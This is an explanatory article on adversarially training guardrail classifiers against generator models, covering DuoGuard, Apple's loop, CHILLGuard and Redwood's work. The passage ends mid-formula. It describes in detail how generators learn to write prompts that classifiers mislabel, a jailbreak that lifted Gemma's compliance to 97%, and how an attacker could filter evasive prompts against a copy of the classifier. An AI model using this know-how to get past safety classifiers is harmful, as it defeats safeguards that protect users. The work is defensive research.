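# Training safety classifiers against adversarial text generators, and how the generators break down

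## What is a guardrail classifier, and why train it against a generator?

A guardrail classifier is a machine-learning model, usually a small one, that reads text going into or coming out of a large language model (LLM) and labels it safe or harmful. Companies that deploy chatbots run one as a second safeguard, because a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answers them anyway. Guardrail classifiers also make mistakes. One way to reduce these is to have a language model, the generator, write examples that the classifier gets wrong, and then retrain the classifier on them. The generator can also learn from the examples that the classifier got wrong, so that its next batch is harder to classify.

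*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used such a loop to build a multilingual classifier called DuoGuard and reported large gains. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, reported more mixed results. It also described how the generator sometimes wrote text that did not fit its intended label and sometimes stopped producing coherent language.

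### Where the classifier sits

The classifier stands between the user and the LLM. It scores each prompt, and the system blocks those that score above a set threshold. Otherwise the LLM answers, and a classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. Some guardrail models write out the word "safe" or "unsafe" as a chatbot would, occasionally with an explanation, which takes longer. Deng and colleagues instead replaced the last layer of a pre-trained language model with one that outputs a classification directly.

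Speed matters because the classifier delays every message it checks. DuoGuard, with half a billion parameters, takes about 16 milliseconds per input, while the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model from Meta, takes about 59. A larger model might still be worth the wait if it made far fewer mistakes, so Ilin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters and another with 7 billion on the same two datasets. The small one scored slightly higher on both, so they kept it. This result is weak evidence about size in general, because it is a single comparison and both models did badly on one of the datasets.

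### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 1,000 prompts reach a classifier and 50 of them are harmful. The classifier flags 60 prompts, of which 40 are harmful and 20 are safe. The 20 safe prompts are false positives, so the false positive rate is 20 out of 950 safe prompts, or about 2%. The 10 harmful prompts that it let through are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

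F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 here by flagging everything. Accuracy would be a poor guide because this classifier labels about 97% of the prompts correctly, while one that never flagged anything would still get about 95% right.

A false negative lets harmful text through, and a false positive blocks a legitimate question. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compared 18 guardrail models, found that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 had far higher false positive rates than false negative rates, and blocked so much safe text that they were much less useful in practice.

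F1 also depends on the threshold. If the threshold in the example is raised until the classifier flags only 32 prompts, 30 of them harmful, precision rises to 0.94 and recall drops to 0.60. F1 is still 0.73, although the classifier now misses twice as many harmful prompts. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) doesn't depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots precision against recall across the threshold's whole range. Ilin and colleagues reported AUPR alongside F1 because it is informative when harmful examples are rare, as they often are in real traffic.

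F1 and AUPR can move in opposite directions. When the Apple team removed suspect examples from its training data, F1 on ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts, rose from 0.49 to 0.59, while AUPR slipped from 0.442 to 0.434. The classifier made better decisions at its chosen threshold but did not get better at ranking harmful prompts above safe ones. A high AUPR can also be uninformative. The team's classifiers scored 1 on HarmBench, but every prompt in that test set is harmful, so precision is 1 at every threshold.

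### What ordinary safety data leaves out

Public training datasets contain few edge cases, which are texts near the line between safe and harmful. According to Deng and colleagues, safe text on sensitive subjects is rare even in English, and the shortage leads classifiers to learn shortcuts. If nearly every training prompt containing the word "kill" is harmful, a classifier can reduce its training error by reacting to the word, and the data has few safe counterexamples to correct it. *Fence* (2026) points out that small guardrail models also lack labelled examples of deliberate attempts to get past them.

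XSTest, a set of test prompts from 2024, checks for this reliance on keywords. It includes harmless questions in alarming language. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives the example "how to kill a Python process?", where the user wants to close a computer program. The problem has shrunk for some recent models. The classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flags only 4% of the benign prompts in XSTest. But XSTest is public and well known, and a good score on it does not rule out shortcuts that it doesn't test for.

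Relying on keywords can also cause a classifier to miss harmful requests that avoid them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) kept the intent of 647 requests fixed and varied only how bluntly they were worded. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the least blunt versions and 94% of the bluntest.

Developers can correct for some of this by hand. For DuoGuard, Deng and colleagues added harmless medical, legal and political questions to the training data and removed some of the harmful examples that relied on particular words. This balancing only helps with patterns that somebody has already noticed, and many such patterns seem to remain. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested 15 guardrail models and found that simple changes to the input could get past most of them.

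### Borrowing from generative adversarial networks

Adversarial training finds inputs that a model gets wrong and adds them to its training data. People can search for these inputs, or a second model can do it and improve alongside the first. The idea of training two models against each other comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which were introduced in 2014 and became well known for producing realistic images. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. The generator learns which images fool the discriminator, which in turn learns from the generator's new images.

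Ilin and colleagues took their loop from this design and call their guardrail classifier the discriminator. A GAN's discriminator separates real examples from generated ones, but a guardrail classifier separates safe text from harmful text, and the generator may write either kind.

In a GAN the labels are always right, because the developer knows which images came from the generator. In a guardrail loop each generated text has only an intended label, safe or harmful, which may be wrong if the generator didn't follow its instructions. A GAN's discriminator also pushes the generator towards realism, since odd-looking images are easy to catch. A guardrail classifier doesn't, because even gibberish counts as a success for the generator if the classifier misjudges it. The usual aim of a GAN is a good generator, whereas a guardrail loop uses the generator to improve the classifier.

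### Why text needs rewards

In a GAN for images, pixel values vary smoothly, so the training program can calculate how a small change in the generator's weights would change each pixel and therefore the discriminator's score. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. A small change in the weights shifts the probabilities, but the chosen token either stays the same or switches to a different one, so the program can't calculate the effect on the classifier's score in the same way.

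Reinforcement learning gets round the gap by trial and error. The generator writes a complete text, the training program gives it a number called the reward, and texts with high rewards become more likely in future. Deng and colleagues define the reward as the classifier's error:

reward = −log p(intended label | text)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label. The reward is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1, so the generator gains most from texts that the classifier gets confidently wrong.

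A policy gradient is a rule for turning such rewards into changes in the weights. The "policy" is the generator's probability distribution over the texts it could write. For each sampled text, the rule finds the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more likely, and moves them in proportion to the reward:

change in weights ∝ average of [reward × gradient of log p(text)]

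In this second formula, p is the generator's probability of writing the text. In practice the program usually subtracts an average reward first, so that texts with below-average rewards become less likely. SeqGAN, published in 2017, used a policy gradient to apply the GAN design to sequences such as sentences, and the Apple paper cites it as the model for its loop. Preference training instead uses pairs of texts, one that fooled the classifier and one that did not, and raises the generator's probability of writing the first relative to the second. DuoGuard trains its generator this way.

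Both methods need something to stop the generator from abandoning normal language in pursuit of reward. The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all texts of p(text) × log [p(text) / q(text)]

Suppose a model can write only two sentences. Before training it writes each half the time, and afterwards it writes the first 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 using natural logarithms. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Subtracting a multiple of this divergence from the reward penalizes changes from the original model but does not prevent them.

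### The Redwood Research experiment

Before these automated loops, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training with people as the adversary. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), they tested whether the method could make failures extremely rare. They chose a simple task in which a language model read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any proposal that introduced a physical injury.

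The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on about 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled, then ran three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, adding 12,514 more. In the third, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements, adding another 4,904. Human labellers checked the examples from every round. Each retraining used the same total number of examples as the baseline, so a larger training set cannot explain the results.

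The researchers then measured how long a contractor needed, on average, to find a new failure (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | Baseline classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time to failure, with or without the tool. The tool helped less than it first seemed to. Ziegler and colleagues reported a tenfold speed-up in an earlier version of the paper, but that figure came from an informal trial with one contractor.

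Doubling the time is a real gain, but a contractor with the tool could still break the final classifier in under half an hour. The test attacks also resembled those in the training data, so some of the gain may come from training on that style of attack. The researchers found no difference on ordinary passages. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a test set of about 100,000, which left almost no room for improvement.

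That low miss rate depended on a very cautious threshold, at which the classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. Because injuries were rare in the test set, precision was only about 9%. A story generator can tolerate these false rejections because it can propose another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' harmless questions would be of little use, so a guardrail classifier has to judge edge cases correctly rather than reject anything doubtful.

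Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the adversary, but it didn't work. They had no automatic way to tell whether a passage contained an injury, which is often only implied, so they relied on people.

Later loops use a model to write the examples. Ilin and colleagues had their generator write 10,000 at a time. At 13 minutes each, people would need more than 2,000 hours to write 10,000 texts that the classifier gets wrong. An automated generator can also adapt after each round to whatever the retrained classifier still gets wrong. However, the labels are checked less carefully. Redwood's labellers judged the passages themselves, while in the automated loops the label depends on whether the generator was told to write a safe text or a harmful one. Ordinary chat models tend to refuse to write harmful text, so both the Apple and DuoGuard teams chose generators that would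 comply.

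## Why use an uncensored model as the generator?

Some chat models refuse most requests to write harmful text. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 1.1, a small chat model from Google, for 10,000 harmful instructions of the kind a malicious user might type. It complied 13% of the time. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted any other useless reply as a success.

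### What refusals do to the data

A developer can delete the refusals, but the remaining examples are unevenly spread across types of harm. Suppose the developer asks for 1,000 insults and 1,000 requests for help building weapons, and the model writes 600 of the insults and 20 of the weapons requests. The classifier then has far fewer training examples of the more dangerous harm.

Keeping the refusals is worse. The training program labels each text according to the prompt that requested it, so "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" enters the dataset as a harmful text. A classifier trained on thousands of these learns to flag apologies. This is especially harmful if the classifier also checks a chatbot's answers, because a safe chatbot should politely refuse harmful requests.

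In a training loop, refusals can also earn the generator a high reward. A reasonable classifier labels an apology as safe, but if the intended label was harmful, the program counts this as a classifier error. Under DuoGuard's reward formula, an apology that the classifier gives a 2% chance of being harmful earns about 3.9, while a harmful text that it gives a 90% chance earns only 0.1. Unless this is corrected, training would make the generator refuse more often.

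Deng and colleagues guard against this by discarding any output that contains a refusal phrase such as "I apologize", in any language. This filter takes little compute, but it misses unusually worded refusals and discards usable prompts that contain an apology.

### How developers make a model uncensored

An LLM learns most of what it knows during pre-training, when it is trained to predict text from an enormous collection that includes a lot of offensive and dangerous material. Developers later train it to refuse harmful requests, which changes how it responds to them but leaves much of that knowledge in place.

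To make an uncensored model, a developer typically takes a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tunes it on instructions paired with helpful answers, leaving out answers that refuse or lecture the user. Eric Hartford and his group Cognitive Computations publish the best-known examples, the Dolphin models. Their names usually include the name of the original model, so dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b is a version of Mistral 7B. The fine-tuning doesn't always need much data. To generate some of their harmful text, Lee and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 100 adversarial examples.

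An uncensored model can still refuse. Deng and colleagues needed their refusal filter even though their generator was a Dolphin model, and they blamed its "internal censorship". They don't report how many outputs the filter removed. The refusals may have come from the underlying Llama 3.1 model, or from stray examples in the fine-tuning data.

### Which models the developers chose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, built a guardrail classifier for Chinese text with a loop modelled on DuoGuard's. Like the Apple team, they used one Dolphin model to write examples in bulk and a different one as the generator in the loop:

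| Classifier | Model for bulk examples | Generator trained in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's | dolphin-2.7-mixtral-8x7b | dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b |
| DuoGuard | None; the seed examples came from public datasets | dolphin-2.9.4-llama3.1-8b |
| CHILLGuard | Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition | Dolphin3.0-Llama3.1-8B |

The models used to generate text in bulk are larger than the ones in the training loops, probably because a model that only writes text needs far less computing power than one that the developer also has to train.

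Deng and colleagues chose their generator because it would write harmful prompts in several languages. About 81% of their two million or so seed examples were in English, and they wanted the generator to produce examples in French, German and Spanish.

For CHILLGuard's bulk data, the researchers collected about 480,000 posts from Quora, X and Weibo by searching for keywords related to 31 categories of harm. They gave the 24-billion-parameter Dolphin model five related posts at a time and asked it to turn them into prompts a user might type, changing as little as possible. They chose this model to avoid excessive refusals and because it prioritizes the developer's instructions over built-in safety filters. It produced 59,520 prompts. The smaller Dolphin model in the loop instead rewrote existing training prompts, four times each, to make them harder to classify.

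Yu and colleagues checked whether the Dolphin model's texts matched their intended labels by having four other language models vote on whether each text was safe or harmful, with a fifth breaking ties. In the final dataset, 33,790 of the 59,520 prompts are labeled harmful and the rest safe. The researchers don't say how many labels the vote changed, so we can't tell from these totals how often the Dolphin model wrote text that didn't match its intended label.

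They also put 18,600 of these prompts into their test set, 36% of the total. A classifier trained on text from one generator may learn to recognise that generator's patterns, and would then score better on this test than on prompts from real users.

All three teams chose an uncensored model to avoid refusals. None of them reports running the same loop with an ordinary chat model as the generator, and nobody has measured how much using an uncensored one improves the classifier.

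### Harmless texts that look harmful

The generator also has to write safe texts. If it wrote only harmful ones, the classifier could reduce its errors by flagging everything on a sensitive subject, and false positives would probably rise as each round of training added more harmful examples. The most useful safe texts are edge cases, such as harmless questions in alarming language, and public datasets contain few of them.

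All three loops use separate instructions for safe and harmful texts. In DuoGuard, the program chooses the instruction based on the seed example's label. The generator has to write a toxic prompt if the seed is toxic and a safe prompt if it is safe, keeping the same subject and a similar tone and length. The new prompt gets the seed's label. CHILLGuard's instructions call for subtler wording that preserves the harmful intent when the seed is harmful, and for a natural prompt without problematic content when it is safe.

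Ilin and colleagues used much shorter instructions without a seed example. For harmful text, they told the generator that it was an uncensored assistant and asked for a prompt with unsafe content. For safe text, they told the same model that it was a responsible, censored assistant and asked for a prompt that sounded as if a person had written it. The safe instruction doesn't mention sensitive subjects, so the generator has to learn during training which harmless texts are difficult for the classifier.

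These instructions can't guarantee the right label. Those in DuoGuard call for text that is "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation", which helps produce edge cases but also makes the right label less clear. As a check, Deng and colleagues had the model that the generator started from rate each text's harmfulness from 1 to 5. They kept texts from safe seeds if they scored 2 or below, and texts from harmful seeds if they scored 3 or above. But that model may share the generator's blind spots. Pressure from the reward makes wrong labels an even bigger problem.

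An ordinary chat model could write the safe texts. Apple's team did this for its bulk data, using censored models for the safe queries and uncensored models for the unsafe ones. But models differ in writing style, so if every safe text comes from one model and every harmful text from another, the classifier can learn to tell the two models apart instead of recognising harm. Ilin and colleagues don't report checking for this. Using a single generator for both labels, as the loops do, reduces the risk.

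### More text without a loop

An uncensored model makes harmful text cheap, so a developer might skip the loop and simply generate a great deal of it. Ilin and colleagues tested this by creating a million extra queries, half of them safe and half unsafe. About 200,000 were paraphrases of existing queries and the other 800,000 were new. The team then trained its 300-million-parameter classifier with different amounts of the extra text. The table gives F1 followed by AUPRC, except for HarmBench, where AUPRC is always 1:

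| Added queries | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench (F1 only) | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 / 0.702 | 0.492 / 0.442 | 0.846 | 0.829 / 0.899 |
| 100,000 | 0.627 / 0.697 | 0.589 / 0.666 | 0.859 | 0.776 / 0.862 |
| 200,000 | 0.650 / 0.737 | 0.581 / 0.644 | 0.859 | 0.813 / 0.894 |
| 500,000 | 0.661 / 0.743 | 0.560 / 0.656 | 0.867 | 0.796 / 0.875 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.647 / 0.746 | 0.554 / 0.565 | 0.881 | 0.855 / 0.890 |

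On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 queries helped a lot, but the next 900,000 undid part of the gain. On WildGuard, another public safety dataset, the extra queries lowered F1 until the total reached a million, and AUPRC never returned to its starting value. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

HarmBench is the only benchmark where F1 never fell as the team added text. Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so F1 there depends entirely on recall, which rose from about 73% to 79%. Recall would also rise if the classifier had simply become more likely to flag any prompt. That would fit the lower F1 on ToxicChat, which also contains safe prompts, but the results don't include false positive rates that could confirm it.

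Selecting synthetic queries worked better than adding more. The Apple team compared each one with real validation examples from ToxicChat, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It kept only the queries close to real ones. Training on this subset gave an F1 of 0.77 and an AUPRC of 0.79 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for the full million queries.

That is a much larger gain than any in the table, but the filter selected text that resembled ToxicChat, and the team then tested the classifier on ToxicChat. The filter may help less on other kinds of prompt. A filter like this also discards text unlike anything in the existing data, so it is likely to discard new kinds of attack.

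These results give a reason to try a loop, which selects texts by whether they fool the classifier rather than whether they resemble known examples.

### Using an ordinary chat model instead

Lee and colleagues generated harmful instructions without an uncensored model. They used a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's refusal training, to raise Gemma's success rate from 13% to 97%. Gemma then wrote 100,000 harmful instructions in a single pass.

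The researchers paired each instruction with a refusal from an ordinary chat model, with a harmful answer from the fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and with no answer. Llama Guard 3 then labelled every pair. Because the labels came from a separate classifier rather than from what the generator was asked to write, the researchers could safely include refusals in the training data as examples of good answers. However, the new classifier also learns Llama Guard 3's mistakes.

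They trained a classifier with 435 million parameters on this data together with an existing dataset, then repeated the experiment with other models writing the instructions. The scores below are averages over four test sets and three training runs:

| Model that wrote the instructions | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None (existing data only) | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Gemma 1.1 chat model, 2B | 0.736 | 0.836 |
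| Phi 3.5 chat model, 3.8B | 0.730 | 0.822 |
| Mistral 0.3 chat model, 7B | 0.734 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.1 chat model, 8B | 0.735 | 0.819 |
| Llama 3.1 before chat training, 8B | 0.735 | 0.812 |
| Llama 2 fine-tuned on adversarial examples, 7B | 0.739 | 0.821 |

The fine-tuned Llama 2 model, the closest to an uncensored one, gave the best F1 by a tiny margin. Gemma, the smallest, gave the best AUPRC. Once the researchers could get around refusals, it made little difference whether the generator had been trained to refuse.

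This weakens the case for uncensored models in one-off data generation. It is inconclusive for a training loop, where the developer keeps changing the generator's weights and a jailbreak that works on the original model might stop working. But training could gradually eliminate refusals without any jailbreak, if the developer filters them out and rewards only the remaining texts.

As with Apple's bulk data, adding more text helped less and less, though AUPRC kept improving up to 100,000 instructions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the generator was starting to repeat itself.

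They also tried a generator trained to write instructions that Llama Guard 3 would rate as harmful. Its data left F1 at 0.728 and raised AUPRC to 0.805, which was worse than prompting Gemma. Because they rewarded the generator for harmfulness and not for fooling the new classifier, this is a poor test of the loops in DuoGuard and Apple's system, but it does show that training a generator isn't always worth the effort.

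A company that develops its own chatbot can instead keep a helpful-only version, which it has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. This version can be more capable than a public model, and the company never has to release it.

Better instructions for the generator can help too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes classifiers trained on synthetic data that follows a "constitution", a set of categories defining harmful and permissible content. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate new data. They also use large pools of benign text to reduce false positives. This text is easy to collect and its labels are fairly reliable, but most of it is far from the line between safe and harmful, so it can't fully replace deliberately written edge cases.

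### The risk of misuse

A generator that has learned to write harmful prompts a classifier labels as safe would be useful to an attacker. With a copy of both models, the attacker could produce thousands of prompts, discard any the classifier flags and try the rest on a real chatbot. Some might also get past other companies' classifiers, since many guardrail models are trained on the same public datasets and may have similar weaknesses.

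Several things limit the danger. The uncensored models are already public, so the extra risk comes only from what they learn in the loop. The developer also retrains the classifier on the generated texts it misclassified, which should close some of the gaps the generator found. A prompt that gets past the classifier still has to get past the chatbot's refusal training. Most of these generators write requests, which are usually less dangerous than the answers, although the underlying uncensored model may also answer them.

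Nobody has measured how large the remaining risk is. Neither Ilin and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues discuss misuse of the generator. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their adversarial prompts, and plan to release the data under usage policies and a licence that forbids harmful use. The licence gives them grounds to object but won't stop an anonymous attacker. Lee and colleagues published their synthetic dataset, classifier and code.

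Attackers can download uncensored models and use them to search for text that a classifier mislabels, so a developer who avoids these models leaves weaknesses for attackers to find. Publishing the data and code lets other researchers check the results and build better classifiers.

These reasons support using an uncensored generator more strongly than they support releasing one. The finished classifier runs without the generator, so a developer can publish the classifier and keep the generator private. Researchers who want to study the method could train their own generator from the published code. Keeping the generator is useful for updating the classifier later, but the developer then has to protect it from theft. A developer who doesn't plan to update the classifier would do better to delete the generator.

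## How does one round of training work?

In one round, the generator writes new examples, the program finds the ones the classifier gets wrong, and both models train on the results. DuoGuard, Apple's system and CHILLGuard all follow this outline but differ in how they reward the generator and in what they check before training on a text. The CHILLGuard team started from DuoGuard's procedure.

### Writing and filtering the variants

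In *DuoGuard* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each round begins with the seed examples. The program gives the generator a seed, a target language and the instruction that matches the seed's label, and the generator writes eight variants. It samples them at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Without some randomness, the eight variants would be the same. Taken literally, the algorithm does this for all two million or so seeds, which would produce more than 16 million texts.

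The generator is more likely to find at least one classifier mistake with eight attempts per seed than with four. If 5% of variants fool the classifier while keeping their intended label, and each attempt is independent, then 34% of seeds will have at least one such variant among eight, compared with 19% among four. Variants of the same seed resemble each other, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

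The program then discards refusals and any variant whose length differs from its seed's by more than 200 characters. This limit is meant to keep variants close to their seeds, but it is loose for short prompts. A variant of a 60-character seed can be up to 260 characters long.

The base model (the generator before any training in the loop) then acts as the judge in the harmfulness check described earlier. Scores of 1 or 2 fit a safe seed, and scores of 3 to 5 fit a harmful one. The judge's weights stay fixed, so its standards don't drift as the generator changes. It gives the score before a short justification, so the reasoning can't improve the score.

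The judge's published instruction is to decide whether the prompt is unsafe in "the French language and cultural context", although the same template is used for every language. This may only be a mistake in the appendix, but if the program used that wording throughout, the judge was rating German and Spanish prompts by French standards.

Finally, the current classifier labels each variant, and the program compares that label with the seed's.

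### Sorting the variants into four levels

The program now has two facts about each variant: whether the classifier got it wrong, and whether the judge's score fits the seed's label. Deng and colleagues combine them into four levels:

| Level | Classifier wrong? | Score fits the label? | Use in training the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Preferred |
| 2 | No | Yes | Rejected |
| 3 | Yes | No | Rejected, if the seed has no level 2 variant |
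| 4 | No | No | Not used |

For each seed, the program looks for a level 1 variant and pairs it with a level 2 variant. Both texts follow the instruction, so the main difference between them is that one fooled the classifier. Taking both from the same seed also keeps the subject roughly constant. Otherwise, the generator might learn only that the classifier is worse on some subjects.

If a seed has a level 1 variant but no level 2 variant, the program uses a level 3 variant as the rejected text. Both texts fooled the classifier, so the pair trains the generator to keep the label. Deng and colleagues describe this as a weaker signal that still improves instruction following. If no variant reaches level 1, the program skips the seed. A better classifier therefore leaves fewer pairs to train the generator on, although the paper doesn't report how many pairs any round produced.

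The harmfulness score seems to have two conflicting uses. The filtering step discards variants whose score doesn't fit the label, but level 3 consists of exactly those variants. Most likely, the program keeps them out of the classifier's training data but still uses them to build pairs for the generator.

### One seed and three variants

DuoGuard's reward for the generator is −log p(correct label | text), where the program takes the correct label from the seed. This reward equals the classifier's cross-entropy loss, so the generator is trained to increase the same quantity that the classifier is trained to reduce.

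Take a harmful seed with three variants, and assume that the classifier flags anything with a probability of harm above 0.5:

| Variant | Probability of harm | Reward | Judge's score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.105 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.916 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.609 | 1 | 3 |

C earns the highest reward, but the judge rates it as completely safe. If the judge is right, the classifier was right too, and C counts as a mistake only because it inherited the label "harmful" from its seed. The program therefore prefers B to A and leaves C out. Without A, it would have preferred B to C.

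For a safe seed, the correct label is "safe". If the classifier gives a harmless question a 0.8 probability of harm, the correct label gets only 0.2, and the reward is again 1.609.

In their theoretical analysis, Deng and colleagues turn the difference between two rewards into the probability of preferring one text to the other. For B and A this is σ(0.916 − 0.105), or 0.69, where the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The practical algorithm ignores the size of this difference and only checks whether the classifier chose the wrong label. B would be a level 1 variant at a probability of 0.4 or 0.001, and the program treats the preference as certain in both cases. If a seed has several level 1 variants, the paper doesn't explain which one the program picks.

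### Updating the generator with DPO

Deng and colleagues train the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). They chose DPO over proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, because it is more stable and needs less computing power. DPO can train on texts that were all written and scored beforehand, while PPO needs new texts from the generator during training.

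In its standard form, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p_ref(w)) − log(p(l)/p_ref(l))])

- w is the preferred text ("winner") and l is the rejected one ("loser").
- p(w) is the probability that the generator now writes w, given the seed and the instruction, and p(l) is the same for l.
- p_ref is the corresponding probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that the generator should stay close to.
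- σ is the sigmoid function.
- β (beta) sets how strongly the loss holds the generator to the reference model.

The program averages this loss over all pairs and adjusts the generator's weights to reduce it. The loss falls when w becomes more likely or l becomes less likely, in each case relative to the reference model.

In the example, w is B and l is A. If the generator starts as an exact copy of the reference model, both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If, after some training, the generator is twice as likely as the reference model to write B and half as likely to write A, the expression in square brackets is log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.386. The loss falls only to 0.686 with DuoGuard's β of 0.01, but would fall to 0.626 with a β of 0.1.

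Because β is small, the loss barely falls as the expression in brackets grows, so training keeps pushing in the same direction. To bring the loss down to 0.1, the expression would have to reach about 22.5 with a β of 0.1, and about 225 with a β of 0.01. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 50-token text could reach 22.5 if each token became about 1.6 times as likely. To reach 225, each token would have to become about 90 times as likely, which is impossible for any token whose probability is already above about 1%. Most of the 225 would have to come from making the rejected text less likely. DuoGuard's generator trains on the pairs only once per round, with a learning rate of only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it probably stops well before the expression gets that large.

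The settings also include an "RPO alpha" of 0.4, which the paper doesn't explain. In common DPO software, a setting with that name adds a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred text. This would help because the DPO loss can fall even while both texts become less likely, as long as the rejected text's probability falls faster.

### Retraining the classifier

Only the misclassified variants that passed the filters join the classifier's training data, presumably because the classifier has little to learn from variants it got right. The data accumulates from round to round, so the classifier keeps training on earlier mistakes as well as new ones.

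Deng and colleagues then train a new classifier on the enlarged dataset. For stability, they start again from the pre-trained language model Qwen2.5-0.5B rather than from the previous round's classifier. Restarting also prevents a bad batch of data from permanently harming the classifier's weights, provided that the developer removes the batch before the next round.

The classifier is slightly more complicated than the reward formula implies, with 12 outputs, one for each category of harm. A text can belong to several categories, and a safe text has the label 0 for all of them. The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the 12 yes-or-no decisions, so the classifier also has to learn what kind of harm a text contains.

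The generator is always one round behind the classifier. The program builds the generator's training pairs from the old classifier's mistakes, and the classifier learns from those same mistakes before the next round starts. The updated generator therefore writes variants for a classifier it has never trained against. In the first round, the generator has had no training in the loop, so any gain the classifier makes from its variants comes from selecting the classifier's mistakes, not from training the generator.

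A round takes about 74 hours on hardware comparable to Nvidia's H100 chips. Writing and checking the variants takes 48 of those hours, training the generator takes 16 and training the classifier takes 10. A developer who skips training the generator saves less than a quarter of the time.

English fell from 81% of the seed data to 13% of the synthetic data in the first round, while German made up 35%, French 27% and Spanish 24%. This may be because the classifier made more mistakes in the languages it had seen less of. The shift could also reflect how many variants Deng and colleagues requested in each language, which they don't report.

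### How Apple selects hard examples

Ilin and colleagues first train their 300-million-parameter classifier on a combination of public safety datasets, then calculate its loss on each training example. They discard the 20% of examples with the highest loss. From the rest, they keep those with a loss above the dataset's average, which they call "hard but learnable".

The discarded examples are the ones that the classifier still gets badly wrong after training on them. Many may be mislabeled or garbled, and a generator that imitated them would produce more faulty examples. The 20% figure is a rule of thumb that the researchers say further experiments could refine. If only 5% of a dataset is faulty, the rule also discards sound examples that the classifier gets badly wrong.

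Suppose there are ten training examples with these losses:

0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 2.5, 4.0

The rule removes the examples with losses of 2.5 and 4.0. The average of all ten losses is 0.87, so only the example at 0.9 is kept. If the average covered only the eight remaining examples, it would be 0.27, and the examples at 0.3 and 0.6 would be kept too. The paper's wording better fits an average over the whole dataset. The choice matters because a few large losses can raise the average a lot.

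An example can also be "hard" without fooling the classifier. A loss of 0.3 means the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.74. DuoGuard would count that as a correct answer and leave it out of the classifier's new training data.

In the simpler version of Apple's method, called "tuned", the generator then trains on the selected examples with ordinary fine-tuning. Each training example gives the generator a fixed instruction to write a safe or unsafe prompt, and training makes it more likely to answer with the hard example. The generator writes 10,000 new examples, and the classifier trains on them. Unlike DuoGuard's classifier, it continues from its existing weights.

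The "tuned" generator is trained to imitate human-written and synthetic examples that were difficult for the classifier. It gets no feedback on whether its own texts fool the classifier, and they may or may not be difficult in the same way. In this respect it is closer to the bulk data generation that the Apple team had already tried than to an adversary.

### Training the generator with GRPO

The other version, called "aligned", gives the generator feedback on its own texts. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each output relative to others sampled with it. Ilin and colleagues present this as an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, but the labels in their results suggest they applied it to an already fine-tuned generator.

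The reward r for each text is the classifier's loss. The program first compares it with the other rewards in the batch:

R = (r − average r in the batch) / (standard deviation of r in the batch)

It then adjusts the generator to increase the following objective:

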